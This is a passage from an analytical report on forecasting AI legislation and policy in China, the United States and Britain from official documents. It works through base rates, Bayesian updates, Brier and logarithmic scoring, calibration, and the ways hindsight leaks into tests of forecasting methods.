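The 75 and 25 percent completion rates for Categories I and II are averages for the previous two legislatures. The more recent one completed 52 of its 69 Category I projects, or about 75 percent, and 14 of its 47 Category II projects, or about 30 percent.

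Those rates count reviews, which can come years before a law passes. The State Council had already submitted the Financial Stability Law when the five-year plan came out in September 2023. In March 2026 the chairman of the Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, was still planning to pass it that year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Other bills move quickly, such as the law on cross-border corruption, which passed 73 days after its first reading in late August 2026.

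Most delays happen before the legislature sees a draft. NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* explains that State Council agencies draft most bills and sometimes use them to take powers from each other. The Ministry of Finance's draft changes to the Budget Law, for example, removed the central bank's authority to manage the national treasury. The legislature restored it after experts and legislators objected. A comprehensive AI law could easily cause similar disputes, since seven bodies signed the generative AI rules of 2023 and each may want to keep its role.

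NPC Observer also notes that Chinese statutes usually codify reforms that officials have already tested. Some of that testing is now happening locally. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, described local AI legislation as exploratory work for later rules on AI safety. These local trials make a national law more likely eventually, but they also give the central government a reason to wait for the results.

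The Road Traffic Safety Law is a useful comparison because it also has to deal with a new technology. The previous five-year plan listed it in Category II. In 2023 the State Council was "preparing to submit" a revision, and in 2025 it moved the revision to the group it planned to submit. The revision reached the legislature in August 2026, more than three years after the 2023 agenda.

### Updating the odds after 39 months

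A forecaster can use these rates to estimate the chance that the Standing Committee will review a bill devoted to AI before its term ends. Suppose that the chance was 75 percent in September 2023, the average for Category I projects, and that the review was equally likely to come in any of the 54 months to March 2028. By December 2026, 39 of those months had passed without a draft, and 15 remained.

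In September 2023, the chance of a review in the last 15 months was:

0.75 × 15/54 = 0.208

The chance of getting through the first 39 months without a review was:

1 − 0.75 × 39/54 = 0.458

Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of a review in the time left:

0.208 / 0.458 = 0.45, or about 45 percent

If there were 72 projects like this one, a 75 percent rate would mean that the legislature reviews 54 of them, one each month, and never reviews the other 18. After 39 months, it would have reviewed 39, leaving 33. It would review 15 of those 33, or 45 percent, before the term ends.

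If the same calculation started from the 25 percent rate for Category II projects, it would give only about 8 percent. The choice of category therefore affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and the AI law doesn't clearly belong to either category.

Even for Category I, 75 percent was probably too high a starting point, because 22 of the 79 numbered projects had already reached the legislature when it published its plan, and eight of those had passed. If the legislature reviews 75 percent of the whole list, that is about 59 projects, made up of those 22 and 37 of the other 57. The review rate for the other 57 is therefore 65 percent. The AI law had no draft in 2023, so 65 percent is a fairer starting point, and using it lowers the chance of a review in the time left to 34 percent.

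The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that reviews come evenly, and ministries may hurry to finish before the term ends. If 40 percent of the reviews came in the last 15 months, instead of the 28 percent expected at an even pace, the estimate would rise from 34 to 43 percent.

### What the 2026 wording is worth

The stronger language of 2026 should raise the estimate. The most informative word is "comprehensive", because officials would be less likely to use it if they were planning only another small amendment. The legislature also added drafting to its agenda in May, after listing only research in March.

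But the State Council listed the law by name in both 2023 and 2024 without submitting a draft, so a promise to accelerate it deserves limited weight. The planning agency's statements in July and November mostly repeated the May agenda, so they shouldn't count as two more independent signals. There are also few signs of the steps that usually precede submission. The government published a draft of the planned Finance Law for comment in March 2026, and the State Council's executive meeting discussed the central bank law in May, but no one seems to have reported either step for an AI law.

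One reasonable assumption is that the 2026 wording is twice as likely if a bill is coming by March 2028 as if one isn't, which doubles the odds of a bill. A 34 percent chance means odds of 34 to 66, so doubling gives odds of 68 to 66, or a 51 percent chance.

The estimate should fall again because the AI item has no title and no body responsible for submitting it, while an average Category I project has both. The legislature can also satisfy the five-year plan without a separate law, and has arguably done so by amending the Cybersecurity Law. Halving the odds for these reasons brings the estimate back to 34 percent. The Antarctic law is a reason not to cut the odds further.

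The factors of two and one half are judgements, and they cancel exactly only by coincidence. A forecaster who thought the new wording tripled the odds and the missing title cut them by only 30 percent would get 52 percent. One who thought the wording raised the odds by half and the missing title cut them by 60 percent would get 24 percent. About one in three is a sensible central estimate, but the evidence can't rule out a figure as low as a quarter or as high as a half.

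China is less likely to pass the law by March 2028 than to review it. MLex reported that the legislature reviewed 40 proposals over the year before March 2026 and adopted 24 of them, or 60 percent. Applying that rate to a 34 percent chance of review gives about a 20 percent chance of passage. This estimate is rough because some of the 24 had been through earlier readings, and a bill that first arrived in late 2027 would have little time left.

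The next agendas will be a better guide than another speech. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025) shows that the legislature's leaders approved the 2025 plan in principle in December 2024 and revised it the following April. They may be deciding on the 2027 plan this month, although the public probably won't see it until spring. If the State Council then puts an AI law in the *ni tiqing* group with a named drafter, the chance of a review by March 2028 should rise to around two thirds, similar to the rate for bills on the 2025 list. If the law is still on neither list in May 2027 and the legislature has no draft, the estimate should fall to a quarter or less, because only ten months will remain.

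## Does the method work where governments change by election?

A government document shows what a government wants to do while it holds power. China's State Council still controlled its legislative agenda three years after first listing an AI law on it. In the United States, the administration that wrote the country's main AI policy in October 2023 left office within fifteen months, and its successor revoked the policy.

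Elected governments also have no equivalent of *People's Daily*, whose coverage Chan and Zhong expect to change before policy does. A version of the Policy Change Index built on the front page of the *New York Times* would mostly measure what the newspaper's editors found newsworthy.

### The end of Biden's AI order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order was about 20,000 words long. It gave federal agencies many tasks with deadlines and required AI companies to share safety test results with the government.

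Software could already read the order about as well as people could. In *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents*, Kramer, Leavens and Scarlat (2024) gave three policy analysts four hours to list the organisations the order named, the tasks it gave the health department and the actions due within six months. The analysts' average F1 score was 0.83, and the two best AI systems, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, each scored 0.82. But Gemini found only 40 percent of the actions due within six months, which matter most to a forecaster. Those models are more than two years old, and current ones should miss fewer.

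But even a perfect list of deadlines would not have helped anyone predict the order's repeal, because Biden's officials had no reason to write that their policy would end if they lost the election.

Joe Biden's opponents said repeatedly that they would repeal his executive order on AI. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel it "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). In its platform of July 8, 2024, the Republican Party (2024) promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order". Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and signed a replacement three days later (Fortune, 2025). The repeal came about thirteen months after the rally and 196 days after the platform was issued.

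A program that measured emphasis could easily have overlooked the pledge. It wasn't among the twenty promises at the front of the platform, and the section on AI was only two sentences long. The second sentence supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", which is too vague to score.

The platform couldn't show who would win, so a forecaster needed to combine it with a forecast of the election:

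chance of repeal = (chance Republicans win × chance they repeal) + (chance Democrats win × chance they repeal)

Suppose that in July 2024 each party had a 50 percent chance of winning, and that the chance of repeal was 95 percent under the Republicans and 2 percent under the Democrats. The overall chance of repeal was 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02, or about 49 percent. Someone who read only the administration's documents might have estimated 2 percent. When the Republicans won on election night, the chance rose to 95 percent, although no government document had changed.

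The 95 percent forecast is reasonable because a president can revoke a predecessor's order alone. The forecast should have been much lower if the promise had been to repeal a law, because Congress would have had to agree.

### Counting what the AI Action Plan delivered

Trump's replacement order told officials to write an AI action plan, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the White House published one that July. It made 103 recommendations. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked each of them against public evidence as of August 27, 2026, about thirteen months later:

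| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

How well the plan predicted policy depends on what counts as success. A forecaster who predicted some progress on every recommendation would have been right at least 68 percent of the time. Predicting that every recommendation would be completed would have been right 7 percent of the time, or 39 percent if agencies had finished everything that the Wilson Center couldn't verify. A recommendation counted as completed if an agency produced the document or programme the plan asked for, whether or not it achieved anything.

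The Wilson Center found the most progress where one department could carry out a recommendation by issuing a document. The plan called for a review of rules that hold back AI, and the White House science office asked the public for examples in September 2025. In December an executive order set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to fight them in court, where judges will decide the outcome.

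Construction and financing took longer. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centres, but the audit found no completed data centre or new power supply attributable to the plan. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for a programme to export American AI but hadn't publicly named any winning packages. The government also hadn't created the market in computing power that the plan proposed.

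A forecaster could have anticipated some of this in July 2025 by asking who had to act. CSET's tracker of the plan's provisions lists the responsible body, supporting bodies and type of action for each. Recommendations that need only guidance from one agency should get higher odds than those that need construction, money from Congress or a deal with another country.

### A reversal without an election

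The Action Plan was a poor guide to the biggest change in American AI policy since its publication. In an order signed on June 2, 2026, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described this as a sharp change for a president who had campaigned against Biden's safety rules. Trump was president throughout, so a forecaster who allowed only for changes of government would have missed this change.

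There was some warning, but most of it came from the press. *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* (高, 2026) reconstructs the events from news reports. The White House had planned to sign an order with a 90-day window on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony that morning. Trump said the order might hold back American companies. The version he signed twelve days later was reportedly almost identical except for a shorter window, so the cancellation was not the end of the plan.

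According to 高, the White House had split into three camps. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter limits, the technology adviser David Sacks wanted companies to move fast, and the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary favoured a voluntary early look at new models. The final order was close to the third position. A forecaster who knew about the camps could have guessed that a compromise was possible, but official documents don't usually report such disputes.

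The order was then a misleading guide to what came next, because it ruled out any mandatory licensing or approval. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign users from its newest model, and at the end of June OpenAI limited the first release of a model to partners whom officials approved one by one. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

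Trump has also made mentions of AI in American documents harder to count. An order of September 29, 2026 replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that it directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. If agencies comply, the count of "artificial intelligence" in federal documents will fall sharply from the last quarter of 2026, much as mentions of Made in China 2025 did while that policy continued. Adding "SI" to the search terms would produce false matches, because it also stands for the International System of Units, which federal measurement scientists often write about.

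### How often do bills become law?

Researchers have much better base rates for American bills than for executive orders, because Congress considers thousands of bills and records what happens to each.

Most bills introduced in Congress die in committee. In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (2012), Yano, Smith and Wilkerson studied 51,762 bills introduced in the House of Representatives from 1993 to 2010, of which about 13 percent survived committee. They trained models on the earlier Congresses and tested them on the last one. Their basic model used facts about the sponsor and the committee, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. They then added the bill's text in several ways, for example by sorting bills into kinds such as trivial, recurring and important, or by comparing them with earlier bills. Adding the text significantly reduced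 the number of errors, although improvement was hard because predicting that every bill would die would already have been right about 87 percent of the time.

In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017), Nay forecast whether bills in Congress would become law. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, Congress enacted 2,513, or about 3.6 percent. Nay trained a model on past Congresses, used it to forecast every bill in the next one, and repeated the process up to the 2013–2014 Congress, which avoids leakage of later information into the forecasts.

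Nay also compared a model that used only a bill's text with one that used only its context, such as the sponsor's party. A model that combined the two always did best. When a bill had just been introduced, context predicted its fate better than text, but text did better with the latest version of the bill and the latest information. A plausible reason is that Congress amends bills that are moving, so their later wording partly reflects progress they have already made. Text is therefore least useful to a forecaster who wants early warning.

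Unlike the Policy Change Index, these models can only make predictions about bills that already exist. They can't predict in January that a senator will propose AI licensing in December.

Together, the two studies give a bill that has cleared committee roughly a 27 percent chance of becoming law, since 13.2 percent of bills get that far and 3.6 percent become law. This assumes that few bills skip committee, which isn't quite true. The studies also cover different years, and one covers only the House. The estimate is probably too high for AI regulation because it includes many uncontroversial bills, such as those that name post offices.

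Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by September 17, 2026. At a 27 percent rate, about three of them would eventually become law.

### Did anything warn of the frontier AI bills?

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

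Readers of earlier texts had good warning of the subject. The original FRONTIER Act had appeared over four months earlier, on July 23, with Republican and Democratic sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed its main requirements as transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. A burst of other proposals followed in September. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) described Kennedy's bill alongside a proposed ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Anyone following Congress could have predicted more bills by the end of the year.

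Forecasts based on the earlier documents would probably have been wrong about state laws. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws, and the July bill proposed uniform rules to avoid a patchwork of them. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version, which may explain part of the change in content.

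The texts also contained little evidence about whether Congress would pass anything. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill in September. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Both reports were accurate, but a forecaster who read only the first would have been too optimistic.

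The election matters more for these bills than anything in their text. Bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so each of the three is very unlikely to become law under its present number. But Democrats will then control Congress, and Trahan and Schiff, now in the minority, can reintroduce the same text as members of the majority. Including this sort of context improved Nay's forecasts. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers.

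Congress often puts the text of one bill into another, so it could create a regulator through a defence or spending bill while the database records the original bill as failed. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting the passage of one numbered bill or of any law with similar contents.

### Do parties keep their promises?

Governing parties keep more of their promises than many voters think. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. It counted only pledges specific enough to check and recorded whether each was at least partly fulfilled by the end of the government's term.

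Parties that entered government were much more likely to see their pledges fulfilled than parties that didn't. Pledges were most likely to be fulfilled when the party governed alone, with or without a majority in the legislature. In coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party that made it held the prime minister's post or if another governing party had promised something similar.

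These results support using party platforms to forecast policy, as long as the forecaster also estimates who will win and whether they will need partners to govern. But the average fulfilment rate can be misleading for any particular promise, because a pledge to revoke an order counts the same as a pledge to pass a complicated law. Counting partly fulfilled pledges also raises the rates. The 75 percent rate for China's Category I projects isn't comparable with these rates because it counts reviews.

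### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour won a large majority in July 2024 and governed alone, which puts it in the group with the best record in the pledge study. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. Less than two weeks after the election, the King's Speech said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". This wording was weaker than the manifesto's, and the government's list of planned bills didn't include one on AI. A forecaster could have noticed both that day, as readers of China's 2023 agenda could have noticed that the State Council was only "preparing to submit" its AI law.

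More than 28 months later, Britain still had no AI bill. The government had done better on promoting AI. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the science and technology department (DSIT), said the government had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions (76 percent) within a year. But the government was assessing itself, while the Wilson Center was an outside auditor that wanted public evidence. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

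Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that in October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. But that same month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

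Andy Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on November 30. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the plan he announced, in which Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The statement described AI as approaching a "dangerous tipping point" but announced no AI bill. It promised to pass the cyber security bill, but summarised it without mentioning the powers over AI companies. Someone who judged policy by the tone of the speech would have expected a new law, when the powers were in amendments to the cyber security bill.

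Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, indicated that international principles should come first. Britain hopes to agree them at a summit in November 2027. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, warning that a dedicated AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, 2026). A separate AI bill before the summit therefore looks unlikely, although Burnham conceded that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place sooner.

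Labour's pledge hasn't failed yet, because the next general election isn't due until 2029. If Parliament passes the October clause and ministers use it, Labour could reasonably say it has introduced binding regulation without a separate AI law, much as China's legislature did by amending the Cybersecurity Law.

### What to read instead of a party newspaper

Platforms and manifestos are the best source for what will change after an election, and forecasters need to read those of every party with a realistic chance of power. These documents are less useful later in a term. By June 2026, the Republican platform was almost two years old, and Trump's testing order set policy in nearly the opposite direction.

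Consultations commit a government to very little, but they can show what officials are considering before they decide. They often reveal opposition too, because companies and campaigners publish their replies. In September 2025, the White House asked the public about rules that held AI back rather than about gaps in protection, which showed that it was leaning towards deregulation.

Committee reports are easy to misread because committees can't make ministers act. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, but its report was weak evidence that a bill was coming. The government's reply on November 20 was much more informative. In it the government stressed the role of existing regulators, as Business Quarter noted, and ten days later Burnham declined to promise a bill. British governments normally reply to such reports within about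 two months, so a forecaster knows roughly when to expect one.

Spending shows which activities a government can sustain. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That makes more testing likely, although the single total doesn't show how much is for testing. Funding testers doesn't give them a legal power to test, so the Budget is weak evidence of whether companies would have to cooperate. In the United States, the final spending law is better evidence than the president's budget request.

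Appointments can reveal how leaders see a problem. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and Treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief would be an odd choice for someone who mainly wanted to remove rules. Two months later, Hashim and colleagues reported that the group had given frontier AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. One case can't establish how often such appointments lead to requirements, and analysts have little text to help them interpret the choice of person.

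### Are open systems easier to forecast?

Some people would expect elected governments to be more predictable because they do more of their bargaining in public. An analyst in Washington can read rival bills, see who sponsors them and watch committees amend them. China's ministries argue over drafts in private, so outsiders may learn of a dispute only from the final wording. Researchers can also test methods on tens of thousands of American bills, while China has made only a handful of major national AI decisions.

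The AI cases give this view partial support:

| Event | Best earlier text or report | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order, January 2025 | Republican platform | 196 days |
| Trump orders a voluntary testing window, June 2026 | Reports of the cancelled order | 12 days |
| Three frontier AI proposals in Congress by December 2026 | Original FRONTIER Act | Over four months |
| Burnham declines to promise an AI bill, November 2026 | Government's reply to a committee | 10 days |

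People outside the administration wrote the texts behind the two longer intervals. Such texts give forecasters an advantage they lack in China, where no legal opposition party publishes a plan for government. But people in open systems also publish many plans that fail, and the table leaves these out. Someone who treated every American AI bill as a sign of coming policy would have been wrong far more often than right.

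Elected governments also keep important texts secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could read less of this policy than of China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which regulators published in both draft and final form.

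Anyone forecasting American policy also has to estimate the chance that a judge will block an order. In February 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told the government to stop using its technology. The order was public and clear, and it came from someone with power over the department, so most text methods would have treated it as strong evidence of what would happen. But a court temporarily blocked the designation, as 高 reported. Hegseth hadn't withdrawn the order by early July.

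## How to score and calibrate forecasts drawn from documents

Careful forecasters treat an official text as one piece of evidence among several, because a court can block even an order as clear as Hegseth's. They write down a probability before anyone knows the outcome and later check it against what happened.

### Writing a question that someone else could settle

A good model is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, a question from a crowd forecasting programme that has since closed. For the answer to be yes, Congress had to pass a bill before January 1, 2026, and either the president had to sign it or Congress had to override a veto. The bill had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as mandatory standards or banned uses. Executive orders, research funding, general privacy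 laws and bills that only defined AI didn't count. RAND's staff would decide cases the criteria didn't cover. No such law passed, and the crowd's last forecast was 1 percent.

Small differences in a question's wording can change its answer. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, PhilippSchoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, asked when the EU would adopt its main AI law, which it did on May 21, 2024. Good Judgment Open (2023), a similar platform, asked whether the law would appear in the EU's official journal before May 25. The answer was no, even though the EU had adopted the law four days before that deadline. Someone who predicted the adoption date correctly could still have got the second question wrong by forgetting that publication takes time.

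Some questions are too broad for this treatment, such as CSET's question about the future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. CSET interviewed people involved, broke the question into parts that could turn out true or false, and collected forecasts on each. For a broad question about Chinese AI policy, one part might be "Will the NPC Standing Committee review a bill with 'artificial intelligence' in its title before March 2028?" Xinhua's reports on the committee's sessions would settle it. A traffic law with an AI chapter wouldn't count.

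### From a base rate to a probability

Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in a RAND tournament, gets a base rate from historical data before building a model, according to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*. The base rate matters because major policy shifts are rare, and even a good indicator of a rare event produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a major shift in AI policy comes in 5 percent of quarters, or about once every five years. An indicator built from official text catches 60 percent of the shifts, but also fires in 10 percent of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters there would be 50 shifts, and the indicator would catch 30 of them. It would also fire in 95 of the other 950 quarters. That makes 125 signals, of which 30 are right:

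chance of a shift after a signal = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24 percent

The signal makes a shift almost five times as likely, but the odds are still about three to one against it. The false-alarm rate of 10 percent is the share of quiet quarters in which the indicator fires. It is easily confused with the share of signals that are false alarms, which is 76 percent.

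The result depends heavily on that rate:

| Quiet quarters in which the indicator fires | Chance of a shift after a signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 40% | 7% |

Halving the false-alarm rate from 10 to 5 percent raises the chance that an alarm is correct to 39 percent. Catching every shift while keeping the 10 percent rate would raise it only to 34 percent. Developers of text indicators tend to report the shifts they caught, but forecasters need to know at least as badly how often the indicator gave false alarms in quarters without a shift.

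A quarter without a signal is also evidence. The indicator misses 20 of the 50 shifts and gives no signal in 855 of the quarters without a shift. When there is no signal, the chance of a shift therefore falls from 5 percent to 20 out of 875, or 2.3 percent.

The forecaster should choose these numbers before reading the quarter's documents, because after reading a dramatic speech it is easy to decide that dramatic speeches matter a lot. To check the numbers, the forecaster can confirm that the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average to the old one. In this example, 12.5 percent of quarters bring a signal and an estimate of 24 percent, and 87.5 percent bring no signal and an estimate of 2.3 percent, which averages to 5 percent. An analyst who would raise the odds of a Chinese AI law if the State Council listed it next May therefore has to lower them if it doesn't.

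### Counting each decision once

Budgets, tenders and appointments can strengthen a forecast based on text, but they often result from the same decision as the text. A leader gives a speech, *People's Daily* prints it, the finance ministry adds a budget line and an agency publishes a tender. An analyst who treats these as four independent signs will be far too confident.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. The text signal is six times as likely before a shift as in a quiet quarter (60 percent against 10 percent), so seeing it multiplies the odds by six. They become 6 to 19, which is 24 percent again. For each further item, the forecaster has to estimate how much more likely that item is if a shift is coming than if one isn't, given everything already counted.

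Suppose the forecast is about whether a large new AI subsidy programme will start, and the analyst judges the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Multiplier if it were the only evidence | Multiplier given the items above | Chance after counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | 6 | 6 | 24% |
| Newspaper reports of the speech | 4 | 1 | 24% |
| New budget line | 5 | 3 | 49% |
| Small tender paid from that line | 4 | 1.2 | 53% |

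Multiplying the numbers in the second column would give odds of 480 to 19, or a 96 percent chance. Multiplying those in the third gives 53 percent. The newspaper had to report the speech whether or not a programme was coming, so its reports add no evidence. The budget line adds more than anything except the speech because leaders give many speeches whose proposals the finance ministry never funds.

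Few analysts have enough past cases to measure the third column, so the numbers will mostly be judgements. Recording who made the decision behind each item helps, because two items from the same meeting should count as roughly one piece of evidence. An appointment may be more independent, since leaders choose people for many reasons, but that also makes it weaker evidence about any one policy.

The type of evidence also has to match the question. A forecaster can learn a lot about subsidies from a tender for computing power, but almost nothing about whether chatbots will need a licence. Omissions can also be evidence. If a government promised a programme in March and the next budget has no money for it, the forecaster should usually lower the estimate.

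### Recording the forecast and its date

A probability is only useful for scoring if the record shows when the forecaster gave it. Crowd platforms often display the last forecast before a question closed, when much of the uncertainty has gone. One example is *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a question about the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The crowd's last forecast was 99 percent, and the answer was yes, but the question stayed open until July 2024, almost two months after the EU had passed the law.

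A forecast's score can depend more on when it was made than on the forecaster's skill. One question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* asked whether the United States would add or expand export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. The crowd gave this a 56 percent chance at the end of July and 10 percent in early December. If no new controls came, the December forecast would score well and the July forecast poorly, although the same crowd made both. Metaculus averages the scores of successive forecasts, weighted by how long each one stood. A forecaster who claims to give early warning could instead score only the forecast that stood on a fixed date, such as six months before the deadline.

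### Scoring five forecasts about AI law

In the Brier score, an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0. Answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33. *ForecastBench* (2024), which describes a test of AI forecasters, notes that people get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

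Five crowd forecasts about AI law show how it works. Three are the RAND question, the Good Judgment Open question and the one on foundation models. The others are Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) and Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
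|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament endorses AI Act mandate before June 16, 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.1444 |
| AI Act published before May 25, 2024 | 16% | No | 0.0256 |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| US enacts AI regulation before 2026 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Parliament passes rules on AI personhood | 25% | Yes | 0.5625 |

The average is 0.147, which is much better than 0.25, but the personhood question contributes more than three quarters of the total. If the Parliament had voted the other way, the same forecasts would have averaged 0.047. The resolution test also matters for this question, because the Parliament can't make EU law alone. A yes didn't mean that any AI system had become a legal person.

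### A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be useless

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events rated at 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time, and the same is true at other levels. To check calibration, analysts need far more than five forecasts, which they sort into groups with similar probabilities so they can compare each group with its outcomes.

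Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won and the forecast implied one in ten, but is more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be.

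If major AI policy shifts occur in 5 percent of quarters, an analyst who forecasts a 5 percent chance every quarter would be well calibrated over time without reading any documents. Their expected Brier score would be 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, which looks much better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50 percent. A second analyst, who used the text indicator to forecast 24 percent after a signal and 2.3 percent otherwise, would have an expected score of 0.0423. That is only 11 percent lower, even though the second analyst has real information. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base-rate score on the same questions.

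Paleka and colleagues show how mixing easy and hard questions makes this worse. A set might contain 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5 percent base rate. Someone who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions scores about 0.10, which is a better score. The first person might still be more valuable for forecasting policy shifts.

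They recommend reporting calibration, the Brier score and the logarithmic score together. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the squared error used in the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, but the logarithmic penalty doubles. Plain accuracy is the least useful measure here, because predicting "no shift" every quarter would be right 95 percent of the time.

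### How the answer leaks into a test on past data

Waiting for new events is slow, so researchers usually test a method on old ones. Knowledge of what happened can then leak into every stage of the test, starting with the choice of events. The list used for the Policy Change Index, for example, was chosen in hindsight. It is safer to first write a rule for which events count, such as "any binding AI measure issued by a national body", and apply it to every year.

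The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues use the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a researcher includes that question in a test in 2025, the answer must be no, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026, so a yes could not yet be confirmed. Similarly, a researcher who tests a method this month on whether China's legislature will review an AI law by March 2028 can include the question only if the answer is already yes. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early like this, and at least 10 percent in another were trivial for anyone who knew when the test took place.

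Researchers who write questions from later news make a different mistake, which is to include details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. "Will the State Council issue opinions on 'AI+' by August 2025?" has the same fault, since it supplies the issuer, document type and month.

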